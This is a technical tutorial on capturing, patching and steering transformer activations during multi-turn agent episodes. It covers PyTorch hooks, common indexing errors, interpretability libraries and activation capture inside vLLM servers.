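# Capturing and steering model activations across layers and multi-turn agent conversations

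## What activations are and how an agent conversation produces them

Activations are the intermediate numbers a language model computes as it turns an input into an output. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a score for every token that could come next. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector for that token, a list of several thousand numbers. Unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input. They are discarded when the computation ends unless someone saves them.

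Researchers copy a model's activations to find out what information it holds at a given moment, and change them to find out how its behaviour depends on that information. Most of the methods are easiest to understand on a single prompt with a single answer, but an agent is a harder case. It consists of a language model and a program that repeatedly runs the model, carries out the actions it requests (such as a search or a change to a file) and feeds back the results. An agent's activations therefore come from many separate runs over one growing text, only part of which the model wrote.

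### One token's path through the model

Almost all current agents run on transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the transformer the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The usual variant is the decoder-only transformer, which continues a sequence using one stack of layers, without the separate encoder of the original translation models.

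A layer, numbered $\ell$, is one attention block followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. The hidden size, written $d$, is the length of the vector that the model keeps for each token. The position, numbered $t$, is a token's place in the sequence, counted from the start. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The largest model in that family has 126 layers and a hidden size of 16,384.

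The path begins with a lookup. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector of $d$ numbers, the embedding, and this becomes the starting value $h_0^t$. Every layer then makes two additions to it:

$$\tilde h_\ell^{\,t} = h_{\ell-1}^{\,t} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\!\left(h_{\ell-1}^{\,1:t}\right)$$

$$h_\ell^{\,t} = \tilde h_\ell^{\,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\!\left(\tilde h_\ell^{\,t}\right)$$

The superscript $1:t$ marks the one place where tokens interact. The attention block takes in the vectors of all positions from 1 to $t$, while the MLP takes in position $t$ alone. (The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each block uses it.)

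Attention works by comparison. Each block contains several attention heads, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three weight matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at positions up to $t$, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_t^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \exp\!\left(q_t^\top k_i / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} a_{tj}\, v_j$$

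Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 128 in Llama 3 8B. A final matrix maps $o_t$ back to $d$ numbers, and the head adds the result to the vector at position $t$. This lets a token late in a conversation pick up information from a sentence thousands of tokens earlier.

Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it. After layer 15, the vector equals the embedding plus thirty additions, fifteen from attention blocks and fifteen from MLPs. This running sum is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. Whatever a layer adds persists until a later layer cancels it, which is a large part of why a vector added from outside at a middle layer can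 still affect the output. Elhage and colleagues also dislike the older practice of calling these vectors "embeddings", because they believe the vector at one position often carries information about other tokens as well. For example, the activation at a full stop may hold more information about the preceding sentence than about the full stop.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each vocabulary entry. Llama 3.1 8B produces 128,256 scores, according to the configuration in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). A softmax converts the scores to probabilities, and the serving software uses these to pick the next token.

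The phrase "the activation at layer 15" is ambiguous because activations can be captured at several points within a layer. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a tool that copies internal values out of a running model. DMI-Lib offers separate points for the residual stream at the start and in the middle of a layer, and for queries, keys, values, MLP outputs and logits. Some of these points do not exist in every model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes that GPT-J computes attention and MLP in parallel, so it has no residual stream between them.

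### Why a token's state depends only on what came before

The sums in the attention formula stop at $t$, which programmers enforce with a mask that sets every weight on a later position to zero. As a result, the vector at position $t$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$ at every layer. This follows by induction. The embedding at position $t$ depends only on token $t$. If all vectors up to position $t$ at layer $\ell-1$ depend only on tokens 1 to $t$, then so does the vector at position $t$ in layer $\ell$, because attention uses only those vectors and the MLP processes each position separately.

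Appending text to a conversation therefore leaves the earlier activations unchanged, apart from rounding, but changing or deleting an early token can alter every activation after it. The same word also gets different activations in different places. For example, the vectors for a tool result reading "22" depend on the whole conversation before it.

### Prefill, decode and the key–value cache

A model produces a response in two phases, prefill and decode. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the serving engine vLLM, describes both. During prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in one parallel pass, which is possible because they are already known. The logits at the last input position give the first new token. During decode, the model takes in that token, computes its activations at every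 layer, and produces the logits for the next token. It repeats this, one token per pass, until it emits an end marker or reaches a length limit.

Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, which requires their keys and values. Later text cannot change these, so the engine stores them in the key–value cache instead of recomputing them at every pass. Each decode step then performs the same operations as prefill on a single token, with the earlier tokens' keys and values already in memory.

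The cache is large, at about 131 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 8B. Each of the model's 32 layers has 8 key–value heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. That makes 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, or 65,536 across all layers, at two bytes per number. Kwon and colleagues give 800 kilobytes per token for OPT-13B, an older model whose heads do not share keys and values.

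The cache stores keys and values, which are projections of the residual stream, but not the residual vectors themselves. The engine discards those vectors after their last use in the pass, so a researcher who wants them has to copy them during the pass or run the model over the same tokens again.

Activations also have different shapes in the two phases. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of recording activations from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking, gives the shape as sequence length by hidden size in prefill, and batch size by one by hidden size in decode. For a 600-token prompt, code attached to one layer receives 600 vectors at once during prefill, then one vector per pass during decode. Code that changes the vector at the last position therefore modifies one token's vector during prefill and, if it stays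 active, the vector of every newly processed token during decode.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so to run a program or open a file, it writes a request that the surrounding software, often called the harness, carries out. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to a software library for running open models, gives an example. The model is instructed in its system prompt to answer weather queries in the unit used at the location. The user asks for the temperature in Paris. The model responds with a short structured text that names a function, `get_current_temperature`, and fills in "Paris, France" and "celsius". The developer's code runs the function, appends the call and the returned value, "22", to the list of messages, and runs the model again on the longer list, and the model then answers in a sentence.

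*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. On each pass, the model either calls a tool or writes a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A message to the user ends the loop, but hundreds of tool calls can come before it. The old prompt is normally an exact prefix of the new one. When the conversation approaches the model's context limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it, so the new prompt no longer begins with the whole of the old one.

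Bolin uses "turn" for everything from a user's message to the agent's final reply. Studying activations requires a smaller unit, so here a turn is one model response together with the user message or tool result that precedes it. An episode is the agent's whole run on one task. The Paris example is therefore an episode of two turns.

The model receives a conversation as one token sequence. A chat template, which comes with each model, joins the messages and inserts control tokens that mark who wrote what. In the Paris example, the sequence starts with roughly the system message and then the user's question, each between an opening marker and an end marker. The model's response has the same form, with the tool call inside its own pair of markers. Then come the tool result, under the role "tool", and an opening marker for the model's next response. The template supplies this last marker, called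 the generation prompt. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

Chat templates can differ even between models trained from the same base model. Hugging Face shows two chat models trained from Mistral 7B, one that puts markers around the user's messages and another that puts a role marker before every message. Templates also handle tool calls differently. In the guide's Paris example, the model closes its call and then emits an end-of-message marker. Google's *Llamada a función con Gemma 4* shows a sequence for its own open model in which the marker for the tool's response comes directly after the call, with no end-of-turn marker between them. The "last token of the model's turn" is therefore a different kind of token in the two models, and a vector recorded there may not represent the same thing.

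A tool call is text, so the choice to make one appears in the logits like any other choice of token. At some position, the model assigns a high probability either to the marker that opens a tool call or to the first word of an answer. The activations at that position, and often those at earlier positions it attends to, are the natural place to look for what led to the choice.

### A running example

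The calculations in later sections use an invented episode of three turns and 2,000 tokens. The token counts include the template's markers, and each generation prompt counts toward the segment before the response it opens.

| Segment | Turn | Tokens | Positions | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and user request | 1 | 600 | 1–600 | Developer and user |
| First response, with a tool call | 1 | 100 | 601–700 | Model |
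| First tool result | 2 | 400 | 701–1,100 | Tool |
| Second response, with a tool call | 2 | 80 | 1,101–1,180 | Model |
| Second tool result | 3 | 700 | 1,181–1,880 | Tool |
| Final response | 3 | 120 | 1,881–2,000 | Model |

The model wrote 300 of the 2,000 tokens over three calls, with inputs of 600, 1,100 and 1,880 tokens. If the server discards its cache after each response, the three prefills cover 3,580 tokens in total, and the model computes the system prompt's activations three times. With prefix caching, the server keeps the cache and the model computes those activations only once.

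The prefill over positions 1 to 600 also produces token 601, so a 100-token response takes 99 decode passes, which process tokens 601 to 699. The last pass produces token 700, the end-of-response marker, which normally isn't fed back into the model during that turn. Token 700 therefore has no activations until the next turn, when prefill processes it along with the 400 tokens of tool result. Token 2,000, the last in the conversation, never gets activations unless the model is run once more.

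Real episodes are far longer. *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (2026) analyses three traces of agent traffic in which the median context was roughly 83,000 to 149,000 tokens, the longest ran to about a million, and the cache already held 94 to 97 per cent of each turn's input. Even for the small example, storing one residual vector per layer and token in Llama 3 8B takes about half a gigabyte, for some 262 million numbers at two bytes each.

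### Capture, patching and steering

Researchers do three things with these vectors, usually through a hook, a function that runs when the model reaches a chosen point.

- **Capture** records activations without changing them, and answers the question of what information is present at a given layer and position.
- **Activation patching** replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another run, and answers the question of which layers and positions carry the difference between the two.
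- **Steering** adds a direction, the steering vector, to the activations, and answers the question of whether a push along that direction makes a behaviour more or less likely.

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues list this hypothesis among the field's unproven assumptions. They point out that a direction which makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests may not be the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

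In an agent, a change to one activation can spread through the model's later layers and through the text it writes. Suppose a researcher alters the residual stream after layer 15 at position 650, in the middle of the first response. Activations at positions 1 to 649 can't change, but those in layers 16 to 32 can change from position 650 onwards, because attention carries the alteration forward. If the alteration also leads the model to write a different tool call, the tool returns a different result, and the agent continues with different input from position 701 onwards.

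## How a hook reads or changes a value inside the model

Most open language models run in PyTorch, a library that represents a neural network as nested objects called modules. A module holds weights and a `forward()` function that computes an output from an input. The whole model is a module that contains a module for each layer, and each layer contains modules for attention, the MLP and the individual weight matrices. Dotted names show the nesting. In Hugging Face's implementation of Llama 3 8B, `model.layers.14.mlp` is the MLP of the fifteenth layer, because the count starts at zero. PyTorch's `named_modules()` method lists all these names, and that list is the best place to start with an unfamiliar model.

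When a program calls a module like a function, PyTorch runs the module's `forward()` method and runs any hooks just before or just after it. Code that calls `forward()` directly skips the hooks.

### Forward hooks and pre-hooks

A forward hook runs after `forward()` computes its output, and receives the module, the inputs and the output as arguments. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, any value the hook returns replaces the output, unless it returns nothing, which leaves the output unchanged. The rest of the model then uses the replacement.

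A pre-hook receives the module and its inputs before `forward()` runs, and it can return new inputs. If it returns a single value, PyTorch wraps that value in a tuple, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register module forward pre hook*. Layer 15's output is layer 16's input, so a forward hook on layer 15 and a pre-hook on layer 16 give access to the same vectors.

By default, both kinds of hook receive a module's positional arguments but not its keyword arguments. Hugging Face's Llama layer passes the hidden vectors to its attention block by keyword, so a plain pre-hook on that block gets an empty tuple. Setting `with_kwargs=True` when registering the hook passes it the keyword arguments too, according to PyTorch text reprinted in the documentation of Deepchecks, a library for testing machine-learning models.

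The following code captures the output of layer 15 and then edits it:

```python
saved = []

def hook(module, inputs, output):
    is_tuple = isinstance(output, tuple)
    h = output[0] if is_tuple else output      # batch, tokens, hidden size
    saved.append(h.detach().clone())           # capture
    h = h + edit                               # change
    return (h, *output[1:]) if is_tuple else h

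handle = model.model.layers[14].register_forward_hook(hook)
try:
    logits = model(tokens).logits
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

For the 600-token prompt of the running example, `h` has the shape 1 × 600 × 4,096. `edit` is one vector of 4,096 numbers, and PyTorch adds it at all 600 positions. Layers 16 to 32 then compute from the changed vectors. Deleting the last two lines of the function leaves a hook that only captures activations.

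If several hooks are attached to one module, each receives the module's output with any changes made by earlier hooks. A capture hook attached after an editing hook therefore records the edited vector, even if the researcher wanted the original.

### What an edit at each hook point can affect

The formulas for attention and the residual stream determine how far an edit reaches. The table shows the immediate effect of an edit at layer $\ell$ and position $t$.

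| Hook point | What the edit changes first |
|---|---|
| Residual stream before the layer | Queries, keys and values of every head at $t$ |
| Query of one head | That head's attention weights at $t$ |
| Key of one head | The weight that position $t$ and later positions give to $t$ |
| Value of one head | What position $t$ and later positions copy from $t$, at unchanged weights |
| Output of one head | That head's contribution at $t$ |
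| Residual stream between attention and MLP | The MLP's input and the layer's output at $t$ |
| MLP output | The layer's output at $t$ |
| Residual stream after the layer | The input to layer $\ell+1$ at $t$ |

An edit at position $t$ can reach other positions within the same layer only if it changes a key, a value or the residual stream entering the layer. Any other edit stays at position $t$ until the next layer's attention block carries it to later positions. In Llama 3 8B, 32 query heads share 8 key–value heads, so an edit to one head's key or value affects four query heads.

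Some of these edits are equivalent. Adding a vector $v$ to the MLP output gives the same result as adding it to the residual stream after the layer, because the layer's last step is a sum. Adding $v$ between attention and MLP is different, because the MLP then computes from a changed input:

$$h_\ell^{\,t} = \tilde h_\ell^{\,t} + v + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\!\left(\tilde h_\ell^{\,t} + v\right)$$

The equivalence also fails when the edit replaces a value. Setting the MLP output to zero removes one addition to the residual stream, while setting the residual stream itself to zero removes everything the model has computed at that position so far.

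Most implementations have no separate module for each attention head's output. The attention block joins the outputs of all its heads into one vector and multiplies it by a final matrix, the output projection. In Llama 3 8B, this vector has a slice of 128 numbers for each of the 32 heads. A pre-hook on the output projection can change one slice without changing the other 31. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, edited heads this way to test whether models can report changes to their own activations. None of the eight models did better than chance.

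### Values that module hooks miss

A PyTorch hook can access only what enters or leaves a module, not an arbitrary value in the middle of its computation. Yu and colleagues describe this as a main limitation of the standard hooks. In a Llama model, for example, the module `q_proj` outputs the queries, but an ordinary function then rotates each one by an angle that depends on its position. The attention scores use the rotated queries, and no module boundary lies between the rotation and the scores. A researcher who captures the output of `q_proj` and compares it directly with the keys will get the wrong scores.

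Even when a value crosses a module boundary, replacing it there can leave other copies unchanged. Hugging Face's Llama layer computes the residual stream after attention, keeps it for the final addition, and also passes it to the normalisation module before the MLP. A pre-hook on that module reads the mid-layer residual stream correctly. But if the hook returns a new vector, only the MLP's input changes, and the layer still adds the MLP's output to the old stream. Adding the steering vector to the attention block's output changes the stream itself.

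DMI-Lib, the capture tool that Yu and colleagues built, avoids the problem by changing the model's code. Its HookPoint is a small module that copies each value that passes through it and leaves the original unchanged. A developer can place one anywhere in the computation by adding one line to create it and another to route the value through it. So far the tool only reads values, but the DMI project, a research preview, lists activation steering among its plans.

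Attention patterns are a harder case, because in fast implementations the full table of weights never exists. A simple implementation stores one head's scores for all pairs of positions as a table. FlashAttention and similar fused kernels (single GPU programs that do the work of several steps) go through the keys in blocks instead. For one query, with scores $s_j$, the kernel keeps a running maximum $m$, a running sum $z$ and a running total $o$. For each block $B$ it updates them:

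$$m' = \max\!\left(m,\ \max_{j\in B} s_j\right)$$

$$z' = e^{m-m'} z + \sum_{j\in B} e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'} o + \sum_{j\in B} e^{s_j-m'} v_j$$

After the last block, the head's output is $o/z$. The correct weight for an early key depends on the final $z$, but the kernel discards the early scores before it finishes computing $z$. A hook therefore can't copy the attention weights unless someone rewrites the kernel.

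The usual solution is to switch the model to the simple implementation of attention, which PyTorch users call eager attention. Yu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers and 16 heads per layer. They captured all the attention weights in one pass on a 17-token sentence about John and Mary. One head in layer 2 attended from each repeated name back to its first occurrence, and one in layer 19 put its weight on the first word from every position.

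Doing the same for an agent takes a lot of memory. For the 2,000-token episode in Llama 3 8B, the full tables would hold $32 \times 32 \times 2{,}000^2$ numbers, or about 8 gigabytes at two bytes each, against half a gigabyte for the residual stream. If only a few heads matter, capturing their rotated queries and keys and recomputing the weights afterwards takes less memory. This works only for reading the weights, because an edit to them has to happen while the model runs.

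### How four research libraries handle this

Several libraries save researchers from writing hooks by hand. In *TDHook*, Poupart (2025) compares seven of them, including his own, and notes that most rely on PyTorch's hooks underneath. The libraries differ in how the user names a place in the model and writes an edit there.

| Library | How the user names a hook point | How the user writes an edit |
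|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Uniform names, such as `blocks.14.hook_out` | A function for each name, given to `run_with_hooks` |
| nnsight | The module's own path in the model | An assignment to the value at that path |
| pyvene | A layer and a component in a configuration | An intervention declared in the same configuration |
| TDHook | The module's own path in the model | Get and set calls before the model runs |

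TransformerLens uses the same hook point names for every model. In TransformerLens 3.0, an adapter for each of 48 architectures maps the Hugging Face modules onto standard parts and places hook points on them. The library also renamed its hook points, so the residual stream before the first layer is now `blocks.0.hook_in`, with the old name, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, kept as an alias. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes separate attention hook points for queries, keys and values. It also describes `hook_pattern`, which the attention weights pass through so that a user can edit them.

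The change to 3.0 also affects activation values. The older interface, HookedTransformer, by default merged the normalisation weights into the neighbouring matrices and centred the weights, which preserves the model's predictions but changes its activations. According to TransformerLens, the new interface, TransformerBridge, keeps the original weights, and its activations match Hugging Face's unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. A steering vector computed with the old defaults may therefore not fit a model loaded with the new ones, and the mismatch is easy to miss because old scripts still run. HookedTransformer will remain available through the 3.x releases, and the developers plan to remove it in the next major version.

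nnsight and TDHook keep the model's own module names. With nnsight, the user writes what should happen at each module, and the library carries it out during the forward pass. pyvene, like TransformerLens, has common component names for the models it supports, such as `mlp_output`. It asks for the whole set of interventions in advance, which makes an experiment easy to save and repeat. TDHook copies nnsight's approach in a more explicit form. The user asks for a value and gets a placeholder, the model runs, and the placeholder then resolves to the tensor. TDHook also removes its hooks when the run ends and can stop the computation at a chosen layer, which saves time when a researcher only needs early activations.

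Poupart chose the features in his comparison to highlight TDHook's strengths, so the table is a poor guide to which library is best overall. It is more useful for seeing what each library leaves to the user. For example, nnsight and pyvene come with no ready-made analysis methods, while TDHook has more than 25. His finding that TransformerLens uses extra memory to convert a model into its own format may be out of date, because version 3.0 works on the Hugging Face model directly.

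For agent work, the uniform names are convenient when an experiment covers several model families. With a single model, I expect most researchers would lose little by using plain PyTorch hooks, provided they test them.

### When a capture hook changes the output

A hook that only copies a value should not change the model's output, but Yu and colleagues found an exception. They attached DMI-Lib's hooks to Qwen3-0.6B in the serving engine vLLM and checked whether the output stayed bit-for-bit identical. They tested both fp32, which stores each number in 32 bits, and bf16, a 16-bit format common in practice.

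At bf16, hooks on queries and keys changed the output. The output stayed bitwise identical with hooks on the token identifiers, values, head outputs, attention output, MLP (its input, inner activations and output), final normalisation and logits. At fp32, every hook that could reach its target left the output identical, including those on queries, keys and the residual stream. Hooks could not reach the attention scores and weights at either precision because vLLM uses fused attention.

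The cause is rounding. A compiler normally merges neighbouring operations and keeps the intermediate results at 32 bits. A hook between two such operations forces the GPU to write the value to memory in the model's storage format. In bf16, the value loses precision as it is converted from 32 bits to 16 and back. Numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart in bf16, so 1.003 rounds to 1. In fp32, the value stays at 32 bits. Queries and keys are probably vulnerable because Qwen3 normalises and rotates them in a series of small steps that a compiler would likely merge.

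These results cover one small model in one engine, and they show whether the output changed but not by how much. A rounding difference is usually harmless in a study of averages. It matters more for an agent, because a tiny change in the logits can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and one different token in a tool call can change the rest of the episode. The safest baseline for an editing experiment is therefore a run with the same hooks attached and the edit switched off.

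### Common errors

Layer numbers are the most common source of confusion. The residual stream after layer 15, counting from one, is the output of `model.layers[14]`. It is also entry 15 in Hugging Face's list of hidden states, because entry 0 is the embedding. In TransformerLens it is both `blocks.14.hook_out` and `blocks.15.hook_in`. The residual stream changes by only two additions from one layer to the next, so a vector captured at one layer and added at the next will often still have some effect. The code runs without an error but gives a weaker result at the wrong layer. For Llama models, the last entry in Hugging Face's list already includes the final normalisation, so it is not the raw output of the last layer.

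Many modules return a tuple with the hidden vectors first. If a hook returns only the vectors, the other items are lost, and a later line of the model may fail or unpack the wrong thing. The opposite mistake, treating a tensor as a tuple, is harder to notice. Older versions of Hugging Face's Llama layer return a tuple, but newer ones return the tensor itself, so `output[0]` selects the first conversation in the batch. Code written for the older versions can therefore capture only one conversation from a batch of eight without raising an error.

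Saved tensors can also change after the hook has finished. In PyTorch, `detach()` returns a tensor that shares memory with the original. If the model later runs an in-place operation such as `h += mlp_output`, the saved "before" vector silently becomes the "after" vector. The risk is greater in serving engines, which reuse GPU memory aggressively. Calling `clone()` inside the hook avoids this by copying the data. Hooks that edit activations should also avoid in-place changes, which can alter a baseline that another hook saved without cloning.

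A hook stays attached until someone removes it. If a researcher runs the same notebook cell twice, two copies of the hook each add the vector, doubling the amount added. If an error interrupts the run before `handle.remove()`, the hook also steers the next baseline run, which should be unsteered. The `try` and `finally` lines in the code above prevent the second problem. PyTorch also offers hooks that attach to every module at once, but they are meant only for debugging and profiling.

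The last error is specific to text generation. Code that works on a full prompt often assumes that a token's index in the tensor is its position in the sequence, but during decode the tensor holds only one token. Suppose the researcher wants to edit the 600 prompt tokens of the running example and writes `h[:, :600]`. This selects the right tokens during prefill, but in each of the 99 decode passes it selects the one new token, so the hook also edits the whole response. An index such as `h[:, 300]` would raise an error instead. Ferrara avoided this problem by having his hooks edit chosen prompt positions only during prefill, and he tested on artificial inputs that they made no changes afterwards.

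### The do-nothing hook test

A simple test catches many of these errors before an experiment starts. It runs the complete editing code with an edit that should change nothing, such as adding a zero vector or multiplying by one. Ferrara uses a scaling operation that leaves the activation unchanged at a strength of one.

1. Load the model in a fresh process, run a fixed prompt without hooks, always pick the most probable token, and save the logits and the text.
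2. Attach the real hook with a zero edit, run the prompt again, and compare. Log the shape of the tensor at every call.
3. Compare the captured vectors with the same layer in Hugging Face's own list of hidden states.
4. Replace the zero vector with a large one at a single position. The logits must change, and the activations at earlier positions must not.
5. Remove the hook and run once more. The output must match the first run.

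Step 1 needs a fresh process because a hook left over from earlier work would affect both runs equally, so comparing them would not reveal it. A difference in step 2 usually comes from a badly rebuilt tuple or a change of number format, for example a 32-bit vector added to 16-bit activations. Step 3 catches wrong layer numbers and overwritten tensors. A hook that never runs would pass every check except step 4. A zero edit gives the same output at any position, so only the log and step 4 can reveal an edit that reaches the wrong tokens. For the running example, the log should show one call with 600 positions and 99 calls with one position each.

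Ferrara's study has a related control, the sham run, in which the model answers the same questions with no intervention. This measures how often a model claims that something changed when nothing did. A sham run can't replace the do-nothing test because it doesn't run the editing code. To check that code, Ferrara required a separate test for each kind of target, confirming that an edit changed the declared object. For attention heads, the test also checked that the edit stayed within the selected head's slice.

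How closely the logits should match with and without a hook depends on the setup. In ordinary PyTorch, with the same inputs and deterministic operations, they should be identical. In a compiled engine at bf16, even a correct hook can cause a difference, as Yu and colleagues' result for queries and keys shows. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small networks, need more tolerance because a tiny error can change which networks the token goes through. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 for one such model, Mixtral, at half precision. That figure compares two implementations rather than runs with and without a hook, so it is only a rough guide. A better tolerance comes from running the unhooked model several times on the same machine and measuring how much its logits vary.

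## Capturing activations in high-throughput inference servers

Agent experiments generate a lot of text, and Hugging Face's Transformers library, where most of the hooks described so far run, is slow at generating it. Servers such as vLLM and SGLang are much faster, mainly because they process many requests in each pass. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model in vLLM on one A6000 GPU and measured about 68 tokens per second with one request at a time and about 7,560 with many requests together. At 300 generated tokens each, a thousand episodes like the running example would take about 74 minutes at the lower speed and 40 seconds at the higher one, excluding prefill and tool time. Batching also keeps the GPU busy during tool calls, since other episodes can use it while one waits for a search result.

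Another reason the largest open models need a server is that they do not fit on one GPU. Goodfire had to spread Kimi K2 over eight.

High-throughput inference servers gain speed by rearranging the computation. As a result, hook code that works in a notebook can, on a server, capture the wrong tokens or steer the wrong conversation without raising an error.

### Four optimisations that break simple hooks

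Continuous batching merges requests as they arrive. In Hugging Face, a hook on a layer receives a three-dimensional tensor: batch, tokens and hidden size. A server can instead place the tokens of all requests end to end in a single two-dimensional tensor. If one pass of Llama 3 8B contains the 600-token first prompt of episode A, the 1,100-token second prompt of episode B and one newly generated token from episode C, the hook receives a tensor of shape 1,701 × 4,096. Adding a vector to the whole tensor steers all three episodes, even if the researcher only meant to steer A. The usual expression for the last token, `h[:, -1]`, returns the last of each token's 4,096 numbers.

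Chunked prefill splits a long prompt over several passes, which limits memory use and stops one long prompt from holding up other requests. With a chunk size of 512, the 1,880-token prompt in the third turn of the running example takes four passes, of 512, 512, 512 and 344 tokens. A hook that keeps only its latest capture ends up with 344 of the prompt's 1,880 vectors. A hook that edits "the last position" edits positions 512, 1,024, 1,536 and 1,880, although only position 1,880 is the end of the prompt. To find a token's position in the prompt, the code has to add the number of tokens in earlier chunks to the token's index within its own chunk.

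Tensor parallelism divides each layer's weight matrices among several GPUs, called ranks. Each rank computes a partial output $y_r$ for every token. An operation called all-reduce then adds the parts and gives every rank the sum:

$$y = \sum_{r=1}^{R} y_r$$

A hook that runs before the all-reduce captures only one rank's partial sum. If it adds a steering vector $v$ on each of $R$ ranks, the summed output becomes $y + Rv$ instead of $y + v$, so on eight GPUs the steering is eight times as strong as intended. After the all-reduce, every rank holds a full copy of the output. Capturing on all eight ranks then stores the same data eight times, and steering on only one rank makes the copies differ. Queries, keys and values stay split across ranks. With Llama 3 8B on four GPUs, for example, each rank has 8 of the 32 query heads and 2 of the 8 key–value heads.

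CUDA graphs are the most awkward of the four. During decode, starting thousands of small GPU operations from Python can take longer than running them, so the server records the sequence of operations once and replays it on later passes without running the Python code. A line such as `saved.append(h)` in a hook runs only during the recording. If the hook adds a vector, the server records the addition and repeats it in every replay, for whichever requests are in the batch. An `if` statement keeps its outcome from the recording.

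The easy solution is to turn off CUDA graphs. According to vLLM's debugging guide, `--enforce-eager` disables both CUDA graphs and compilation, while setting `cudagraph_mode` to `NONE` disables only the graphs. This is fine for a small experiment but too slow for a large one. Yu and colleagues tested two versions of DMI-Lib's capture code on Qwen3-1.7B at a batch size of 64. The version that used Python callbacks, which prevent graph replay, added 22 per cent to the time of a prefill step and 64 per cent to that of a decode step. The version that used recorded GPU operations added 1.4 and 5 per cent.

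In vLLM's implementation of Llama, a layer returns the MLP output and the rest of the residual stream as two separate tensors, because a fused kernel adds them at the start of the next layer. The residual stream after the layer is their sum, so taking `output[0]`, as one would in Hugging Face, captures only the MLP output.

### How vLLM-Lens processes a request

vLLM-Lens is a plugin from the UK AI Security Institute that captures and steers the residual stream inside vLLM. It leaves the server's batching as it is and works out during each pass which rows belong to which request. Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, the plugin's documentation, describes how this works.

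1. The researcher adds arguments to an individual request. `output_residual_stream` lists the layers to capture. `apply_steering_vectors` holds the steering vectors, each with its layers, a scale, token positions and a setting for norm matching.
2. The plugin removes these arguments from the request and sends any steering vectors to vLLM's workers, the processes that each run one GPU. If the workers have no hooks yet, it attaches them.
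3. During each pass, the hook reads two pieces of vLLM's own metadata. `query_start_loc` gives the boundaries between requests, and `req_ids` gives the request that each segment belongs to. For the pass with episodes A, B and C, the boundaries are 0, 600, 1,700 and 1,701, so an operation for A applies only to rows 0 to 599.
4. Steering runs on every tensor-parallel rank, because all copies of the residual stream have to change. Capture runs only on rank 0, because the copies are identical.
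5. The hook moves captured vectors to ordinary CPU memory and compresses them without loss.
6. When the response is complete, the plugin collects its activations from the workers and cuts off any surplus. The surplus exists because vLLM's scheduler often runs a few tokens ahead before it stops. The activations then go back to the user together with the text.

Each request carries its own arguments, so two episodes in the same batch can run with different steering vectors while a third runs unsteered as a baseline. This is convenient for agent experiments, which usually compare conditions by running the same tasks many times. The plugin also works with Inspect, the Institute's framework for evaluating models and agents. In Inspect, the activations appear in the metadata of each model response, so they are already separated by turn.

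The plugin handles models that span several machines. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes (small classifiers trained on activations) over 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model. This took under four and a half minutes on four machines with four H100 GPUs each.

The main limitation of vLLM-Lens is that it can only access the residual stream. Anyone who needs queries, keys or MLP outputs has to add hooks to its source code.

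### Capturing inside a CUDA graph

IBM's plugin, vLLM Hook, captures activations with CUDA graphs enabled. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the plugin reserves a fixed buffer for each layer before the server records its graphs. The recorded operations then copy activations into these buffers on every pass. Python code outside the graph runs before and after each pass to match each row to its request and empty the buffers afterwards.

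The plugin has one worker that captures hidden states, one that captures queries and keys, and one for steering. A configuration file lists the layers, heads and token positions, and a request can override the steering settings. One example file lists 41 attention heads of IBM's Granite 3.1 8B and limits query capture to the last token. A separate analysis step then recomputes those heads' attention weights from the saved queries and keys. Users can still attach ordinary PyTorch hooks, but these run only in eager mode.

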